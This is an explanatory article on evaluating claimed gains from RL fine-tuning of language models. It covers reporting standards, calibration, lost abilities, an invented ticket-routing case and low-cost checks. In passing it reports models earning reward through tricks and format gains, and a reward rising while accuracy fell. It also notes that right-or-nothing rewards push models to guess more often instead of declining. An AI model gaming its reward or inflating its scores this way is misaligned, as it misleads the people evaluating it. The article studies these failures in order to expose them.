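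Developers can also unknowingly claim that a gain carries over. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that separates existence proofs from general claims. For example, "This model routed these tickets correctly in May" is an existence proof, while "This model can route tickets" is a general claim that needs a justification, because it attributes an ability to the model and implies that it will also route tickets correctly in June.

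### Three published standards

Several researchers who found inflated gains have also proposed what papers should report. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend how to test reasoning models. Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for claims about RL with verifiable rewards, and Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol that focuses on the checker that determines the reward.

| | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Gupta and Joshi |
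|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | At least ten runs on small tests, with mean and standard deviation | At least three seeds, with an interval or standard deviation | Seeds or variance |
| Sampling | Settings tuned for each model, enough room for long answers | Same settings and attempts for both models, with a curve over the number of attempts | Pass@1 together with pass@k |
| Grading | Answer matching that tolerates different notation | Scores under several judge prompts | The checker's error rates on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training |
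| Memorised questions | – | Text search, partial-prompt probe and one clean test | Contamination probe and tests newer than the model |
| Unanswered questions | – | Number unanswered, accuracy on shared questions, calibration | Share of invalid responses |
| Control runs | – | – | Random and format rewards |
| Release | Code, prompts and outputs | Prompts, dataset versions and filtering rules | Checker's verdicts and code |

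All three agree that one run is not enough, that readers need to know exactly how the developer sampled and graded the answers, and that others should be able to repeat the test. They disagree about sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues want the best temperature for each model, while Tu and colleagues want one shared set-up. Tuned settings are better for someone choosing a model to install, because the model will run with them. Shared settings help measure what training changed because they remove one other difference between the models, but they can put the starting model at a disadvantage if the developer picked them for the trained one. Testing both models under each model's settings takes four evaluations and shows whether the choice of settings affects the measured improvement.

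Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker twice, since one that looks reliable before training may be much less so by the end. In one study they cite, a checker that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. They also ask for results from more than one model family, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model.

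None of the three lists requires an SFT run for comparison, so a paper could satisfy all of them and still credit RL with what SFT would have achieved. Nor do they require the best prompt for the untrained model, proof of which checkpoint the training started from, or a test that resembles the job the model will do. "Repeated runs" could also mean repeated training or repeated testing. Hochlehnert and colleagues, and apparently Tu and colleagues, mean repeated tests of one finished model. Gupta and Joshi list seeds under training but give no number.

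The standard also leaves out lost abilities, although Tu and colleagues evidently meant to include them. Earlier in their paper they write that the standard requires either a reward for following instructions or a separate test of it, but it contains neither. Chandak and colleagues make a simpler request that would fill several of these gaps. They ask that every paper come with the trained model and its answer to each test question, so that outsiders can run the missing comparisons themselves.

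### What to report besides the target score

A score can rise merely because the model says "I don't know" less often, which Tu and colleagues call attempt inflation. Their test on factual questions also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into groups by confidence:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

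A model that is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right has an ECE of 0.3.

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5 | 0.598 |
| Distilled 14B (reasoning SFT) | 102 | 10.5 | 0.692 |
| RL-trained 14B | 103 | 10.0 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

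The distilled 14B model attempted about 1,030 more questions than the instruction-tuned one, but was less accurate on those that both answered. If a tenth of the extra attempts were right, the model would gain about 100 right answers and 930 wrong ones. A score that treats unanswered questions and wrong answers alike would count the extra right answers without penalising the wrong ones. The distilled model's confidence was also less reliable. If both models were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 72% for the instruction-tuned model and 80% for the distilled one, though each was right only about one time in nine.

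DeepSeek distilled its 14B model from the base Qwen2.5-14B, not the instruction-tuned version, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, and other differences in training may contribute. "Unanswered" also includes responses from which the script couldn't extract an answer. In the DeepSeek rows, R1 answered more questions than V3, was right more often on the shared questions and was better calibrated, which shows that the drawback is avoidable.

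If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a wrong guess scores the same as a refusal, which is a plausible reason why models attempt more questions after RL. SFT on examples that always contain an answer never shows the model when to decline. Developers can penalise wrong answers more than refusals, as OpenPipe did with its email agent, or add training examples in which the model declines to answer. They should always publish separate figures for the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and left unanswered.

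Readers also need to know what the model got worse at. After GRPO, the word-overlap score of the model trained by Raj and colleagues rose from 67 to 79 on extracting answers from English passages, but fell from 37 to 17 on the same kind of test in Indian languages. The model answered those Indian-language questions in English 92% of the time after training, up from 9% before. No part of the reward checked the language of the answer.

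An average score might not have revealed this. The researchers trained another version with added instruction-following tasks and rewards for Indian languages. It did much better on the tests where scores had fallen, but scored 14 points lower than the first version on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 13 points lower in programming. The two versions' overall averages were nearly identical.

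The model's job determines which lost abilities matter. Getting worse at poetry doesn't matter for a model that only writes function calls. If the model also has to reply to customers in Hindi, its developer should test it in Hindi.

### One claim, with and without its evidence

In this invented example, a software company announces: "We used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model that routes support tickets. Its accuracy rose from 61% to 88%, beating a leading frontier model at 84%." The model assigns each ticket to a team, or passes it to a person if unsure.

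| Missing from the announcement | What its absence leaves open | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Size and date of the test | Chance, or training tickets in the test | 1,000 tickets, all newer than the training data |
| The starting model with full instructions | Whether training was needed | 79%, with a description of each team and ten examples |
| The frontier model with the same instructions | Whether a poor prompt held it back | 87% |
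| Tickets passed to a person | Whether the model only guesses more | 80 for the well-prompted starting model, 10 for the trained one |
| Runs with other training | Whether RL contributed | RL alone 82%, SFT alone 86%, SFT then more SFT 87%, SFT then RL 88% (averages of three runs) |
| Tickets about a new product | Whether the gain carries over | 76%, against 74% for the well-prompted starting model |

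Better instructions account for 18 of the 27 points in the announcement, and the other 9 are a real gain from training. If the trained model gets 130 tickets right that the well-prompted starting model got wrong or passed on, and loses 40, the paired 95% interval for that gain is about 6.5 to 11.5 points. The lead over the frontier model shrinks to one point. If those two models differ on 130 tickets, with 70 in favour of the small one and 60 against, the interval runs from about −1 to +3, so they are statistically tied.

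The starting model sent 130 tickets to the wrong team. The trained model sent 110 to the wrong team and left 70 fewer for a person to sort. If a misrouted ticket wastes half an hour and a hand-sorted one takes two minutes, training saves about 12 hours per thousand tickets. Ten of those hours come from the 20 avoided mistakes, a breakdown that can't be worked out from accuracy alone.

SFT alone reaches 86%, and RL ends 1 point ahead of continued SFT. To judge whether that lead is real, the company needs to know how much results vary between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, two averages of three runs can differ by 1.3 points by chance. The company has no good evidence that RL did anything that more SFT would not have done. On the new product, the 2-point lead could also be due to chance unless the test has well over a thousand tickets.

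The company could support this claim: "After SFT and RL, our 3B model correctly routes 88% of tickets about our existing products. Without training, it correctly routes 79% with detailed instructions, and a frontier model routes 87%. We found no clear benefit from RL over more SFT, and no clear improvement on a new product." The small model is still worth installing if it is much cheaper to run than the frontier one.

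### What a small team can afford

A team of two people with one GPU can gather this evidence if their model's outputs are short. A ticket router writes a few tokens per ticket, so testing it on 1,000 tickets takes minutes. Some evaluations need far more compute. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours to test 39 models and modes, or about 90 GPU-hours each, because they sampled each question 32 times and many answers ran to thousands of tokens.

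The table ranks the checks by cost, with rough estimates for a model that gives short answers.

| Check | Rough cost | Failures it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the recorded starting model with the same prompt and code | Minutes of GPU time | Wrong checkpoint, borrowed or badly measured baseline |
| Count changed and unanswered questions | Minutes of work | Chance, extra guessing |
| Read 50 answers from each model and regrade them leniently | An afternoon | Format gains, checker errors, tricks that earn reward |
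| Test the other abilities the product needs | A few GPU-hours | Lost abilities |
| Write the best possible prompt, with examples | A day or two | Gains available without training |
| Collect new cases and grade them without knowing which model answered | Several days | Memorised or overused questions, biased judges, poor carry-over |
| Train briefly with a random or format reward | Part of a training run | Gains that any reward would produce |
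| Train the missing SFT and RL arms | One run per arm | Credit given to the wrong method |
| Repeat every arm | Three or more times the above | Lucky training runs |

The checks in the first three rows take less than a day and would have exposed several of the largest errors in published work. Rerunning the starting model properly exposes the low baselines that Chandak and colleagues found, and checking the recorded path caught the false 40-point gain. Reading answers matters because a rising reward is weak evidence of improvement. *What Broke & Why*, which covers work done on one or a few GPUs, describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

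Adding test problems is often the best use of a small budget. *TLA-Prover* (2026) first tested its model, which writes formal specifications of software, on 6 held-out problems. The standard error was about 20 percentage points, too large to tell a real improvement from chance. The test set was then expanded to 30 problems, but a model that solves half of them still has a standard error of 9 points.

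Deciding beforehand what would count as success takes little effort. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fixed its thresholds before the RL runs. One part of the reward then produced a 9-point improvement, which the paper reported as falling short of the threshold. Without a threshold set in advance, it would have been easy to present the same improvement as a success.

If the model is small, repeating the training costs less than the objection implies. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) reports 168 GRPO runs using LoRA on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Together they took about 850 GPU-hours, or about 5 GPU-hours each. At that rate, training four arms three times each would take about 60 GPU-hours. This would cost about $120 at roughly $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by the costs in *Confucius3-Math*, which is less than a day's wages for someone to grade tickets.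 For such a model, the training checks belong higher in the ranking. But the GRPO run by Raj and colleagues took 763 GPU-hours, and twelve runs of that length would cost about $18,000.

The same paper estimates the variation between runs from 84 configurations, each run twice. The two runs differed by 0.90 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.80, so the paper treats any difference below 1.56 points between two-run averages as noise. A small team can do the same with the experiments it is running anyway. It should use its own figure, because the variation differs between projects. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to find the right place to click on a screen, three GRPO runs differed by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests.

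A team that can't run a check can still make a narrower claim. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (2026) describes RL for a model that writes checklists from X-ray images. RL raised a discrimination score by 9.7 points, but in a single comparison run, SFT with the correct labels raised it by 15.1. With a second model, the gain from RL was 2.1 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 7.7. The researchers therefore claimed only that, for the model on which they had repeated the result, a verdict on one sentence per image carries enough information to teach the task. They did not claim that RL was the better method or that it would work on other models.
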